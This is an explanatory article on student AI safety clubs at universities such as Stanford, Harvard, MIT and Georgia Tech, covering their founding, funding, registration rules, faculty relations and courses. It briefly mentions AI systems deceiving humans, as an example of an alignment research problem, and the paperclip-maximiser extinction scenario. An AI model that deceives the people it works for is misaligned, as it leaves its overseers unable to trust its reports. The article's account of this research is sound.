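# Student AI safety groups and their relations with machine learning faculty and campus AI ethics communities

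## What student AI safety groups are and whom they depend on

A student AI safety group is a student-run university organization that aims to reduce serious risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Its members read research together, invite speakers, teach newcomers, and do their own research when they can find a supervisor. The groups began to spread in 2022, and several of the early ones grew out of effective altruism clubs. They look like other academic clubs, but many of their founders think AI could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless, and much of their money comes from donors outside the university.

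An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A July 2023 Washington Post article, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, described the AI version as a very capable system that fixates on a goal, even a dull one like making paper clips, and wipes people out in pursuit of it. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. One alignment problem, which a member of the Harvard group described to Harvard Magazine (2024), is how to make sure an AI is not deceiving humans.

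The AI ethics and fairness community consists of researchers and students who study the social harms of AI, including problems of discrimination, surveillance, labor and accountability. One example is a racially biased algorithm that decides who gets a mortgage. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. A follower might compare charities by how much good each dollar does, and then pay for mosquito nets in countries with malaria.

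Alignment and ethics overlap more than you might expect from their names. A mortgage model that discriminates is misaligned, in the plain sense of the word, if the lender never wanted it to. If the lender didn't care, the model is doing what its owner intended but still causes harm, which is one reason ethics researchers don't regard their subject as a branch of alignment.

### An ordinary term

A group's main activity each term is its introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion course for newcomers. MIT AI Alignment's fellowship lasts eight weeks, meets for two hours a week, provides free food and requires no background in AI. Harvard's group, now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), also provides meals. According to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, older students with research experience lead the cohorts, which meet weekly for two hours over lunch or dinner,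 and the group has accepted about half of the hundred-odd people who apply each semester.

Organizers at Georgia Tech publish the fullest figures, for other groups to use. In 2025–26 the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative received about 360 applications for its two fellowships, one technical and one on policy, and accepted about 170. More than a quarter of the fall applicants were not students. The policy cohorts ended at 85% of their starting size and the technical cohorts at 50%. The year before, the organizers Yixiong and Parv estimated in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that fewer than one in five fellows becomes an engaged member, although more than 90% of the organizers and engaged members had once been fellows. Losing half a cohort isn't alarming in a voluntary course, but it makes application totals, which groups like to quote, a poor guide to how many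 students stay.

Harvard and MIT organizers had the same problem in the fall of 2022. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reported over 230 applicants and about 130 students enrolled in 13 weekly reading groups, about 60 of whom were still attending at the time of writing. Many fellows most liked the recent work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes an answer, but the organizers had scheduled it for the seventh and eighth weeks, after many people had left. They also found that discussion improved when everyone did the reading during a longer meeting. Nearly four years later, the Georgia Tech organizers, whose fellows often skipped the readings, were considering going back to the same arrangement.

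The groups also hold talks and paper-reading sessions alongside the course. Georgia Tech's group held eight speaker events in 2025–26, with a median attendance of about 45 in the spring. The organizers said some of the talks went badly because the speakers explained narrow technical papers that the audience couldn't follow. A reading group for graduate students drew about eight people a meeting. *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms* (Yale Daily News, 2025) described a similar mix at Yale, where the club ran paper-reading groups and dinners around an eight-week fellowship. The club admitted 25 students to the fellowship after receiving far more applications.

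Research is the hardest of these activities to run. When Georgia Tech's organizers supplied project ideas and mentored the teams themselves, they expected only two of the six projects to produce publishable work, and both took far longer than planned. The groups advertise much higher totals. According to an April 2026 article from Georgia Tech's own news service, members of its group published 13 papers at top conferences over two years, and MIT's group counts 43 papers by members and alumni. Both figures may be accurate, but they may include papers that didn't come out of the groups' activities, since doctoral students who belong to them would be publishing anyway.

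### How the groups formed

The founding of Stanford's group is the best documented because the founder wrote down his reasons at the time. During the 2021–22 academic year, the organizers of Stanford Effective Altruism (EA) increasingly focused their program on AI. They invited AI speakers to their Monday dinners, organized retreats and ran a technical reading group. Gabriel Mukobi, then an undergraduate, described what followed in a post announcing the new group that summer. Emails advertising a speaker on alignment attracted students the organizers had never met, including some who had heard of the introductory EA course and decided not to apply. Club members who had come to see AI as the most pressing problem often felt they lacked the skills to do anything about it. Other members complained that the club seemed to be only about AI.

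In the spring of 2022 the organizers split off a separate group, Stanford AI Alignment. Mukobi said the split would let the EA club go back to comparing causes and let the new group reach students "without the direct EA association". He explicitly assumed that people can work on alignment without an EA outlook, and that many who would be good at the work find parts of EA off-putting. He chose "alignment" partly to distinguish the group from the Stanford Center for AI Safety, an existing research center, though he also hoped to benefit from the center's standing by affiliating with it. He planned to recruit widely among students, sort them through reading groups, train the most promising and place them in jobs, while leaving unsympathetic AI professors mostly alone for the time being. Within a year he added a note that the group had departed from parts of the plan.

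The Harvard AI Safety Team, as AISST was first called, also dates from the spring of 2022. It began with about 15 Harvard and MIT students who met weekly to read alignment papers. By the end of that year it had become two organizations, one at each university. In March 2023 The Harvard Crimson reported that the Harvard team had 35 students from both universities, with roughly 50 more in its fellowship. Its organizers gave a slightly different reason from Mukobi's for their distance from EA. They wanted students to take up AI safety because it is among the most interesting technical problems, and not only to reduce existential risk or satisfy effective altruist considerations. Their advertising therefore led with the technical puzzles.

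These foundings were connected. Mukobi credited much of his plan to Alexander Davies of the Harvard team and to Michael Chen of the EA club at Georgia Tech, where the student Gaurav Sett founded the AI Safety Initiative in the same year. The new groups also kept their ties to the EA movement. Mukobi expected that a grant from an EA fund could cover the costs, and he planned to keep sending interested EA club members to the new group.

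The main change was in the pitch. That September, Mukobi emailed Stanford's student lists, promising free boba tea and warning of "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment", but he did not mention EA. His premise seems to merit some respect, since a student can worry about AI without caring how charities rank. Still, a student who answered the email would not have learned the group's origins from it.

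Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has long been the main funder of these groups. In July 2025 it handed over its support for most of them to Kairos, a nonprofit that trains and funds student organizers.

### How many there are

The Washington Post counted AI safety groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe in mid-2023. The same article also mentions "dozens" of AI safety clubs that Open Philanthropy had helped support over the previous year, without explaining the difference. The figures may differ because some definitions of a safety group include an EA club with an AI reading group, which is what Stanford had before the split, and others don't.

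Later figures are more reliable but cover only groups that Kairos supports, so they are minimums. Kairos lists 65 organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries in its fall 2025 round. In a later announcement, Kairos (2026) put the number of organizers at over 100 a semester, up from 15 when the program was new. If the ratio of organizers to universities has stayed the same, that would mean roughly 80 universities, though this is an estimate and not a count.

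In July 2026, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students willing to start AI safety groups, found such groups at 37 of the top 100 US universities. Its staff compiled the data by hand, and they have a reason to want the number of universities without a group to look large.

Groups also disappear. A club with only two or three organizers can close over a summer when they graduate. New York University was among the Post's examples in 2023, but in 2026 both it and the University of Pennsylvania were on the Seeding Initiative's list of schools without a group. Hazem and galchen2 (2026), two sophomores who were trying to revive Penn's group in August 2026, write in *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!* that it had been quite active until late 2024.

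Any count also depends on what qualifies as a student AI safety group. When Topaz invited organizers to apply for Kairos's program, the invitation included groups on AI policy, AI security and AI welfare (the question of whether AI systems themselves can be harmed) as well as technical safety. Not every group puts extinction first. The founder quoted in the University of Toronto's *Studying AI safety through student collaboration* cited expert estimates of a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades. But the group that students registered with UC San Diego (2025) aims to help mitigate "the full range of AI risks" and to bring in disciplines such as the social sciences.

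### Whom the groups depend on

University administrators control registration, and often the rooms and mailing lists that a club needs. Registration at San Diego involves naming student officers, filing a constitution and having an adviser from the university's staff, according to the group's entry in the university's registry. At Georgia Tech, Yixiong and Parv found that mailing lists sorted by degree and major brought in more students for the effort than any other outreach method. The Pennsylvania students who wanted to restart their group first had to recover its old email account and its page on the university's club site.

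Money can replace some of this. In March 2024, two years after AISST was founded, Harvard had still not officially recognized it, but a donor had paid for an office, and friends spread the word through class mailing lists and chat channels. The MIT group had no office in the fall of 2022 and moved from classroom to classroom. Its organizers listed this as one possible reason it lost more of its participants than the Harvard group did.

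Student groups depend on machine learning faculty for supervision, courses and much of their standing. Yixiong and Parv wrote that Georgia Tech's group had long struggled to offer research projects because it lacked qualified mentors, at a time when "no professors were actively interested in the topic". A year later its organizers had met individually with about eight more professors, which led to new projects and a free conference room. Courses make a club's subject part of the curriculum. Stanford AI Alignment ran a student-led seminar for credit in 2022. In 2023 Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who helped to teach a class on human extinction, told the Post that a postdoctoral researcher would soon teach alignment in the computer science department, as "a regular Stanford class". Edwards had been uneasy about how much of the field's writing circulated on online forums without checks by academic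 experts.

The groups' members are machine learning students, who have plenty of other options. The Georgia Tech organizers write that they compete with the prestigious careers students drift into by default, and they worry about typos on posters and late food. Graduate students are disproportionately valuable to a group because they can lead discussions and supervise beginners. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, calls the group "a third lab" and has recruited many undergraduates from it for his own projects.

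AI ethics and fairness researchers can be rivals or allies of student safety groups. They have expertise that most safety clubs lack, and on some campuses they give students interested in AI's harms an alternative to those clubs. Stanford Critical AI brings together people who work on bias against marginalized communities, surveillance and digital rights. Stanford HAI's *Introducing HAI Student Affinity Groups* offered student groups on topics such as removing bias from data up to $500 a term and a place to meet. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, told the Post that the safety movement had "hijacked" the conversation. Relations at Harvard look less settled. In the fall of 2025 a handout from the university's Berkman Klein Center (2025), which studies the internet and society, listed AISST among the groups students could join and announced a new line of work on the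 tensions between "accelerationist, safetyist, and skeptic" communities in AI.

Student newspapers influence a group's reputation, since their articles may be the first thing a professor or prospective member reads about it. The organizers Yixiong and Parv advise other groups to court campus media as part of building a brand. Early coverage gave organizers little to complain about, as the Crimson in 2023 and the Yale Daily News in 2025 both reported mainly on growth. Reporters covering that growth could also ask about funding, including who pays for the groups' dinners.

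## How a group obtains university recognition

Recognition is a university's formal registration of a student organization, which gives the organization certain rights and duties. A club can operate without it, as Harvard's safety group did for at least its first two years, but an unrecognized club usually can't book rooms, take a table at the activities fair or apply for university funding. The published rules don't single out AI, so a safety group files the same papers as any other club, and no one has to share its views on extinction risk to complete them.

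### Registration, step by step

Harvard College, Harvard's undergraduate school, considers new clubs once a year. Under its *New Org Application and Review Process*, applications open in the second week of the fall semester and usually close at the end of September. The founders submit a constitution based on the college's template, a mission statement of one to three sentences, a roster of at least ten members, and the name of a full-time Harvard employee who will serve as adviser. A committee of staff and student-government representatives reviews the applications. If it approves a club, all the officers attend a training series, and the Committee on Student Life grants recognition at its December meeting, in time for the spring term. Students who decide in October to start a club have usually missed the deadline and would wait about 15 months before they could run a recognized one.

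Clubs also have to renew their recognition. Under Harvard College's *Recognized Student Organization Resource Guide 2022-2023* (2023), each club had to register again every spring, update its officers and adviser, and confirm that it complied with the rules on hazing. A club that did not went on probation for a semester. One of its leaders also had to attend a forum each year, and a club that missed two in a row was disbanded. In a club with two or three organizers, these tasks can easily be forgotten when someone graduates.

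Other universities have similar requirements. UC San Diego's public record for the AI safety group there, created on September 10, 2025, lists the student officers, the adviser, and a fund manager. It also states that registered organizations are independent and that the university is not responsible for what they do. William & Mary's general rules, set out in *Student Organization Recognition*, are close to Harvard's. They require a constitution, ten enrolled students, and a purpose distinct from those of existing organizations.

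Overlap with existing clubs seems the most likely obstacle for a safety group. *‘Through the Back Door’*, by Bandura and Lippit in the Harvard Crimson, cites the co-president of Harvard's student government as saying that 25 to 50 groups applied in a typical year. The co-president also said that the dean's office turned some down, especially when their purpose closely matched an existing club's. A campus may already have an AI club, an EA club and a technology ethics club, and a safety group that grew out of one of them would have to explain why it can't stay there.

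### What the adviser signs for

A faculty adviser is a university employee who formally sponsors a club and need not be a professor. Harvard College requires every independent club to have an adviser, who can be any full-time member of the faculty or staff. Boston University, which has an AI safety group, also requires an adviser, who must be a full-time "exempt" staff member, meaning a salaried employee whom overtime rules don't cover. A doctoral student would not normally qualify at either university, even one who supervises the club's research.

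An adviser's duties are light. Under Harvard College's *Advisor Roles and Responsibilities*, the adviser signs the club's annual registration, helps sort out problems, and passes on what they know when the officers change. The college suggests at least one check-in a semester and lets the club and adviser decide how many meetings the adviser attends. It prefers but doesn't require an adviser with an interest or expertise in the club's subject. In 2022–23 an adviser also had to approve an event before a club could use the built-in audiovisual equipment in some rooms. Boston University asks somewhat more of its advisers, who must chaperone events when the student activities office thinks it necessary.

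None of this commits the adviser to a view about AI or to mentoring research, which is a separate favor and much harder to get. UC San Diego (2025) labels the safety group's adviser a "CSI Advisor" in another version of its record, which suggests the adviser is a member of the student-life staff. If so, the group registered without a computer scientist as its adviser. Georgia Tech's organizers had more faculty support, since Yixiong and Parv thank more than one faculty adviser. But a group can probably still register if it can't find a sympathetic machine learning professor.

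### What recognition brings, and what it costs

Under Harvard's 2022–23 guide, recognized clubs could reserve rooms and outdoor spaces, hang posters, advertise in a weekly email to undergraduates, and recruit at the fall fair and at a spring fair for prospective students. They could also open an account at the university's credit union, raise money on campus, and apply for university grants. Dartmouth lets recognized groups apply for an official email account and web domain.

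The money and rooms that come with recognition matter a lot to most clubs. In the fall of 2023, an unrecognized folk dance club at Harvard practiced outdoors, at least once in the rain, because it had no regular place to meet, according to The Harvard Crimson. That academic year AISST, also unrecognized, had what Harvard Magazine described as a sunny, expansive office with a floor-to-ceiling whiteboard. Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of $151,678 to lease office space for the group.

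A donor can't easily buy a group access to the university's own channels for reaching students. Bandura and Lippit name established mailing lists and the club fair among the things unrecognized groups lose. A new student who finds a club through the official fair or directory also knows that the university is at least aware of it.

In exchange for recognition, the club accepts limits on who can join and lead. Under the 2022–23 guide, most members had to be Harvard undergraduates, and only undergraduates could be officers. Students from Harvard's graduate schools could join, but there seems to have been no provision for members from MIT. These rules would have been awkward for the safety group, which had members from both Harvard and MIT in early 2023 and which the Berkman Klein Center later described as a community of "technical, law, and policy students".

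Harvard has another category for groups that span its schools. According to Harvard's *University Student Groups Handbook* (2025), the schools don't give these groups the same space, funding and advising that they give their own clubs. Harvard may also withdraw recognition if a group's activities conflict with the university's teaching and research mission.

Recognition doesn't make the university responsible for the club. Harvard's independent clubs weren't covered by its insurance and couldn't use its tax-exempt status, and the college declined responsibility for their contracts and debts. This matters more for clubs that sign leases or pay their organizers.

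Some groups decide that the benefits of recognition aren't worth following the rules. An organizer of the Harvard Feminist Coalition told Bandura and Lippit that the group had stayed unregistered on purpose, because it was organizing against the college and didn't want to follow the college's rules. A safety group with its own office would give up less than most clubs by doing the same, but AISST's leaders were hoping for recognition in 2024.

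### Control by outside organizations

Harvard's autonomy rule is the one most relevant to an externally funded club. In the 2022–23 guide, Harvard College required independent clubs to set their own policies "without obligation to any parent organization, national chapter, or charter". No such body could direct or interfere in a club's decisions, or pressure the students who made them. The rule dates back to at least 1950, when *Rules and Responsibility*, an editorial in The Harvard Crimson, quoted part of it in nearly the same words. The editorial treats the rule as protection against an "unsavory" national group that might use a few Harvard men as a front for its own magazine.

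The rule as written is about who makes the decisions, so a grant alone wouldn't break it. A donor can pay for the dinners while the students choose the readings. A problem would arise if the donor picked the officers or made next term's money depend on running a particular program. Advice is fine in principle, since the guide ordinarily counts clubs with advisory boards of "responsible alumni" as compliant.

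The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), an outside organization that supports the groups at Harvard and MIT, is a harder case. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) calls CBAI its "parent organization" on its website and says that CBAI also supports its "sister organization" at Harvard, AISST. Harvard's rule doesn't apply to MIT clubs, but it uses the same phrase, "parent organization", so an administrator reviewing an application from AISST would have good reason to ask what CBAI decides for the group.

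The flow of money makes this a fair question. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* describes a grant of $1,170,000 to CBAI for the operating costs of the two student groups, and the money for the Harvard office also went to CBAI. An organization that receives a club's budget and its rent has leverage over the club, whether or not it ever uses it. That isn't evidence that CBAI tells AISST what to teach or study, and the parties may well have agreed that the students decide. If so, publishing the agreement would settle most of the matter. (Complaints about the money itself are a different issue, since a club could obey this rule perfectly and still have a donor whom other students dislike.)

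### Why Harvard's group changed its name

In March 2023 the group was still called the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), but a year later it was the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). There doesn't seem to be any public explanation for the change, and the mission statement on AISST's website doesn't mention it, but Harvard's naming rules may be the reason.

Harvard College's *Student Organization Name* requires a new club that wants "Harvard" in its name to include either "Harvard Undergraduate" or "Harvard College" together with "Student" or "Students". The college gives "Harvard Journalism Club" as an example of an unacceptable name, and the group's old name, "Harvard AI Safety Team", is unacceptable for the same reason. Bandura and Lippit report that a club without recognition can't use "Harvard" in its official name at all, and that the college reinforced its naming restrictions for registered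 groups in early 2023. The old name therefore broke the rules whether or not the group obtained recognition. The new name drops "Harvard" and adds "Student", which fits the college's requirement that clubs make clear they are student activities.

The timing also fits, and compliance is probably the reason for the new name, but this is an inference from the rules and the dates. One reason for doubt is that enforcement seems to have been loose, since Bandura and Lippit's article mentions two unregistered groups with "Harvard" in their names. Another is that the group still uses its old name in places. Its introductory fellowship page refers to both AISST and HAIST, and its email address uses the old acronym.

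### Refusals and delays

There is no well-documented case of a university refusing to recognize an AI safety group. The clearest delay is at Harvard, where the known obstacle was a general freeze on new clubs, unrelated to AI. In September 2023 the Dean of Students Office announced that it would recognize no new clubs during the 2023–24 academic year. The Harvard Crimson obtained an email showing that the office had been turning applicants away since at least July. The college already had more than 470 independent clubs, and an associate dean had said that this number was out of balance with the resources to support them.

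Harvard's year-long freeze on new club registration coincided with an audit of existing clubs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard DSO Unveils New Club Registration Process After Year-Long Freeze*. The audit followed several financial scandals and eliminated more than 100 clubs. When applications reopened in the fall of 2024, administrators took a larger role in approving clubs. A student advisory committee had collapsed because its members didn't attend, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Dean of Students Office to Play Larger Role*.

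AISST's leaders said in March 2024 that they hoped for recognition soon, but because of the freeze, no new undergraduate club could have obtained it that year. The freeze doesn't explain why the group lacked recognition the year before. It isn't publicly known whether the group applied in the fall of 2022, and an application could have failed for ordinary reasons. That fall, the college turned down a club for students interested in plant-based food that already had about ten people on its leadership board, which surprised the club's president. It is also unclear whether AISST has gained recognition since the freeze ended. The Berkman Klein Center's handout doesn't settle the question, since a research center can recommend a group that the dean's office hasn't registered.

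### Standing through an institute or a course

A group can also gain standing through its ties to a part of the university that already has it. Harvard College formalizes this as the department-sponsored student organization. The 2022–23 guide distinguished it from an independent club as follows.

| | Independent club | Department-sponsored club |
|---|---|---|
| How it gains recognition | Registers with the Dean of Students Office | A Harvard department or office sponsors it |
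| Who advises it | Student-engagement staff and a faculty or staff adviser | The sponsoring department or office |
| Money | The club manages its own | The sponsor may provide funds or accounts |
| Cover from Harvard's insurance | No | Yes |
| Independent of Harvard | Yes | No |

Sponsorship by a department would solve several practical problems for a safety group, but the department has to want it. An administrator can register a club without caring about its subject, whereas a department that sponsors one publicly associates itself with the club, and its professors may object.

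Stanford AI Alignment looked for this kind of help at the start. In 2022 its founder, Mukobi, planned to seek to make it a "child organization" of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which already provided work and opportunities in alignment, or possibly of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, the first Google result for "AI safety". The initiative looks like the more natural parent, given what it worked on, though the research center would presumably have impressed more computer scientists. The plan isn't evidence that either body agreed.

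Looser arrangements are easier to get. The Berkman Klein Center's *Student Leaders In AI* lists an event series that the center organized with AISST in spring 2025. A club can reach a center's audience this way without becoming part of the center. The center also hosts a student-run program in which students from across Harvard's schools discuss AI with guidance from faculty and staff, which is roughly the mix of people that the undergraduate club rules make difficult.

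Stanford's group also used the curriculum. Its student-led seminar in 2022 carried academic credit, so students could study alignment as part of their degree without joining the club. Credit probably helps attendance too, because it gives students who might skip sessions of a voluntary reading group a reason to finish. But a seminar doesn't give the club a room or a table at the fair, and it lasts only as long as students can teach it and a department is willing to offer it. The regular alignment class that Paul Edwards expected would have depended less on the club, but nothing published shows that the seminar led to that class.

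### Restarting a lapsed group at Penn

The two sophomores trying to revive the University of Pennsylvania's group in August 2026 had probably never seen it in operation, since it became inactive after late 2024 and they would normally have arrived in the fall of 2025.

Hazem and galchen2 were the group's two organizers. They had two mentors and places in the Pathfinder Fellowship, Kairos's program for student organizers, which includes funding. They were still trying to recover the group's old email account, its club page, and its Slack workspace and data. The accounts were worth recovering because an old inbox may contain the addresses of former members and friendly professors, and a student searching the club site would find the dormant page even if nobody was reading its messages.

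They don't explain in their post why the group lapsed or say whether Penn still counted it as registered. Its status could affect the steps for reviving it. William & Mary, for instance, has separate requirements for reactivating a dormant club, so students there don't have to follow the route for a new one. Under Harvard's rules for new clubs, two organizers would need to find at least eight more members before they could apply.

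Some rules about advisers and accounts exist to prevent this situation. Harvard and Boston University expect advisers to help when officers change, and Harvard asked in its 2022–23 guide that a club's outside web domain belong to the organization rather than to an individual. If an adviser on the permanent staff had kept a copy of the passwords, the two sophomores might not have had to search.

Lack of interest doesn't look like the main obstacle at Penn. The university has a new AI major and a research center, ASSET, devoted to "Safe, Explainable, and Trustworthy" AI, and the EA group is active. ASSET ran a reading group on AI safety that summer, although few participants were undergraduates. The organizers might find an adviser at ASSET, and perhaps a sponsor.

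## How groups gain faculty support, and why they often lack it

In the summer of 2022, Mukobi planned for Stanford AI Alignment to keep its distance from most AI professors. The group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", by which he seems to have meant professors who didn't think alignment was worth working on. A professor with a low opinion of a new club can share it with two hundred students in one lecture, and Mukobi worried that building a public community among people who rejected the group's premise would hurt its reputation.

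Under the policy, organizers could still ask any professor for a few minutes at the start of a class. They could also approach sympathetic professors, and Mukobi hoped to attach the group to one of two Stanford research bodies that professors helped to run. He meant the policy to last only until the group had a more solid reputation, and perhaps until relations improved between people who work on alignment and people who work on making AI more capable.

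In June 2023 he added a note saying that the group's first academic year had, in his opinion, been quite successful, and that it had "diverged significantly" from some of the plans, but he didn't say which ones. The group may have dropped its policy on professors within weeks or kept it all year. The line is therefore good evidence of what one founder thought in 2022, but we can't infer much from it about how the group behaved afterwards.

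Some of his caution made sense at the time. The group had no papers or alumni to show, and ChatGPT hadn't come out yet. Organizers were also short of time. By Mukobi's rough calculation, one organizer working ten hours a week could look after 16 reading-group members and five core members, and every hour spent on a skeptical professor would have left one less for those members.

But some of Mukobi's goals depended largely on professors. He wanted members to publish at mainstream machine learning conferences, which is much harder for students without a professor, and he planned to judge the group partly by its reputation among AI professors. Avoiding skeptics also meant missing their criticism, which would have been useful to a group about to present its arguments to hundreds of students.

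The policy itself probably did some reputational harm. The Washington Post article that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted in July 2023 quoted the line about unaligned professors, so any professor at Stanford could read that a student club had been sorting the faculty by their opinions. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a group that suffered because it approached a skeptic. Organizers later came to favor more contact. At a workshop for organizers, attendees voted eight to three that most groups do too little outreach to faculty.

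### Four kinds of support

Professors can support a group by signing as its adviser, vouching for it to students, supervising its research, or building courses and research centers on its subject. These forms of support require very different levels of commitment.

Signing on as a group's adviser requires the least commitment. The professor gives up a few hours a year and accepts some association with the club, but gains little beyond contact with keen students. A staff member can often do the job just as well, so an adviser's signature is weak evidence that the computer science faculty take a group seriously.

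Vouching for a group takes even less time but risks the professor's reputation for good judgment. At the University of Buenos Aires, a faculty member who was excited about a new AI safety group emailed students about it and then attended most of its sessions, according to one of the group's founders. The founder found mailing lists great for outreach, while flyers handed out in AI-related classes had only moderate success. A student who ignores a flyer from strangers may well read an email from a professor, and the professor can refer students who keep asking about AI safety to the group.

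The Buenos Aires organizers didn't emphasize catastrophic risks much at first and let the course materials introduce them gradually. A faculty member who attends most of the sessions knows what the group teaches, but the students who came because of the email may not have known, and they were relying on the faculty member's word. This seems fine if the email describes the course accurately, but a professor who vouches for a group without attending would be taking a bigger risk. The founder's account is the only evidence on this case, and it doesn't include how many students the emails brought in.

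Supervising research is a much bigger commitment. A student project needs regular meetings for a semester or longer, and a beginner's work may never become a paper. In return, the professor gets help with research and sometimes money. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $153,820 to Stanford for alignment research by Clark Barrett, a computer science professor, and Scott Viteri, a student. There is no sign that the student group arranged it, but Yixiong and Parv planned to connect Georgia Tech's senior researchers with relevant grants in 2025–26. Help with finding grants is probably more persuasive than an argument about extinction, though a professor who gets involved for a grant may leave when it runs out.

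Courses and centers take the most time and money. The computer scientist Boaz Barak taught Harvard's first AI safety course in the fall of 2025, which needed one professor and four teaching assistants for about 70 students. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant stresses how much time he spent on it. Barak also offered each project group up to about $50 for the midterm project and $500 for the final one, although most spent much less.

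The professor can gain a lot from a course too. Barak, in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, writes that his office hours, which normally attract nobody or a question about homework, turned into fascinating discussions about the future of AI. He also works part time at OpenAI, and he thought a class exercise might inform changes to the company's document on how its models should behave. A center can bring in outside money. According to the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026), companies pay between $50,000 and $300,000 a year for membership, and those on the two higher tiers get help with recruiting.

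### What changed at Georgia Tech

In 2024–25, Georgia Tech's organizers still had no interested professors, so they tried to reach faculty indirectly. They spoke on an ethical AI panel at a conference for the university's online master's program, which created openings for conversations with faculty. They also involved public policy faculty in their written responses to two federal requests for comment.

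Senior faculty mostly stayed away from the group's events, but some came to a tabletop exercise in which players act out a crisis involving advanced AI. The organizers had adapted it from one by AI Futures, a forecasting group, for people with little technical background. Yixiong and Parv report that some of the professors thought the game's conditions were ridiculous but came anyway. These professors seem unlikely to have attended an eight-week reading group on alignment. An article from Georgia Tech's news service, *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* (2025), describes what appears to be the same event, a half-day exercise on national security that the group designed with the campus Model UN club.

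The next year the organizers approached professors directly. According to the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative's July 2026 retrospective, about eight meetings led to the free conference room and several new projects, including a collaboration with the interpretability company Goodfire. The organizers also report that more than six faculty members verbally committed to contribute to an AI safety research center, and that the dean of the College of Computing gave the go-ahead.

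These claims come from the group's own post, which advises other groups on how to succeed and calls the year an outlier. Georgia Tech's news service gives some support to part of the account. In April 2026 it reported that the group had a small number of faculty advisers, and it quoted Tom Conte, the college's associate dean for research, as saying that the group put the university "at the forefront of that conversation" about responsible AI. The article doesn't mention a center.

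The same article describes a student member, Ishan Khire, who works with the computing faculty member Giri Krishnan on using AI to predict the structure of proteins. In the retrospective, which Khire co-wrote, the organizers list "interpretability work on AlphaFold", a protein-prediction system, among the projects that came out of the faculty meetings. These may well be the same project. If so, the students describe as safety research what the university describes as protein research, and both descriptions could be fair. A professor can take on a student for work that fits the lab's existing interests without accepting the group's reasons for doing it.

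The commitments to a center are the weakest item on the list. A professor can easily say yes in an informal conversation, and a dean's approval doesn't guarantee funding. When Georgia Tech announced a different center that would fund collaborative projects across the university, nearly 40 faculty members had already agreed to take part, and a college seed-grant program was to sponsor it for three years. No AI safety center seems to have been announced by early October 2026, but the retrospective had come out less than three months earlier, so the plan could still go ahead.

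The two years at Georgia Tech are weak evidence against Mukobi's policy. The organizers there met with professors when AI was constantly in the news and their group was already a few years old, about the age at which Mukobi had planned to start talking to professors. They also don't say how many of the eight professors were skeptics. Their experience does suggest that an established group loses little by approaching faculty, since a handful of meetings produced at least a room and some projects.

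### The shortage of supervisors

A group on good terms with the faculty can still struggle to find supervisors. Even after their good year, Georgia Tech's organizers wrote that too few faculty work on AI safety, and that students who finish the introductory fellowship have no obvious next step. Many aren't yet good enough for the competitive research programs outside the university. The Georgia Tech group helped build one such program, SPAR, which matches students with outside mentors, but it quickly filled up with applicants.

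This is partly because alignment developed outside universities. A professor who taught a graduate course on it in the winter of 2024 explains in *About This Course* that many of the field's basic ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that are hard to absorb or evaluate. A machine learning professor would have to learn that material before supervising a project on it, and many professors doubt the argument about extinction that motivates much of it. A commenter on the Harvard teaching assistant's post also argued that selection effects in computer science departments leave few people who are very worried about AI in a position to teach such courses. That is plausible, but the commenter offered no evidence.

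The shortage looks worse when safety is defined more narrowly. The Stanford Center for AI Safety lists more than 16 affiliated faculty members in seven departments, but several work on the safety of aircraft, cars and robots, and others on fairness or mental health. A Stanford student has a wide choice of supervisors for a project on whether a robot will hit someone, but fewer for one on whether a language model is deceiving its users. The center does include large language models and alignment among its research areas.

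Georgia Tech's organizers have tried several ways around the problem. In April 2025 they put out a call for student researchers, received more than 30 responses, and set up six summer projects. Under a new arrangement, faculty members mentored the projects while experienced organizers handled the day-to-day work as research managers. An organizer at the University of Chicago said a similar system had worked well there and required little time from the outside mentors.

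The retrospective a year later is less encouraging. It describes six projects that the organizers mentored themselves, only two of which looked publishable. It isn't clear whether these were the same summer projects or a separate batch. If they were the same, the faculty mentors must have been less involved than the organizers had hoped.

In both cases, the organizers blame the poor results mainly on participants and managers running out of time, not on a lack of expertise. Students could easily say yes at the start and slack off later. A professor could have helped by setting deadlines and expecting results, but couldn't have given busy students more time.

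The group also tried having students find their own mentors. Fellows read through the list of SPAR projects, picked a few mentors, proposed ideas, and did research sprints of one or two weeks. The organizers offered to help them contact people outside the university. None of the fellows later pursued a project independently. Of about 40 participants in separate study groups for technical skills, only two still work with the organizers. The organizers now wonder whether the drop-off is worth fixing, since research takes initiative and students who have it may manage without help.

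Georgia Tech does have a shortage of faculty, but these results suggest that it is only part of the explanation. Even with eight more professors supervising, the group would still need students who finish what they start. The case for more supervisors is stronger for students who do, because a motivated sophomore without a mentor can waste a year on a bad question.

### Safety courses taught by faculty

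A few universities have meanwhile begun to teach the subject themselves. *Course Syllabus* shows that the University of Utah offered a for-credit course on human-AI alignment as early as fall 2022. The instructor of the winter 2024 course thought it was about the fifth regular alignment course at any major university, and that all but one of the others had started in the previous six months. That count may or may not include Utah's course, since there is no obvious line between a course on AI and human values and one on alignment.

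In 2023, Paul Edwards said that Stanford would soon offer an alignment class. He didn't give a course number, but he was probably referring to CS120, Introduction to AI Safety, because the instructor's job title and department match his description. Max Lamparth, a postdoctoral fellow, created the course and teaches it in the computer science department. It runs for ten weeks, with weekly quizzes and a final project worth a third of the grade (Stanford, 2024). Stanford scheduled it again for autumn 2025.

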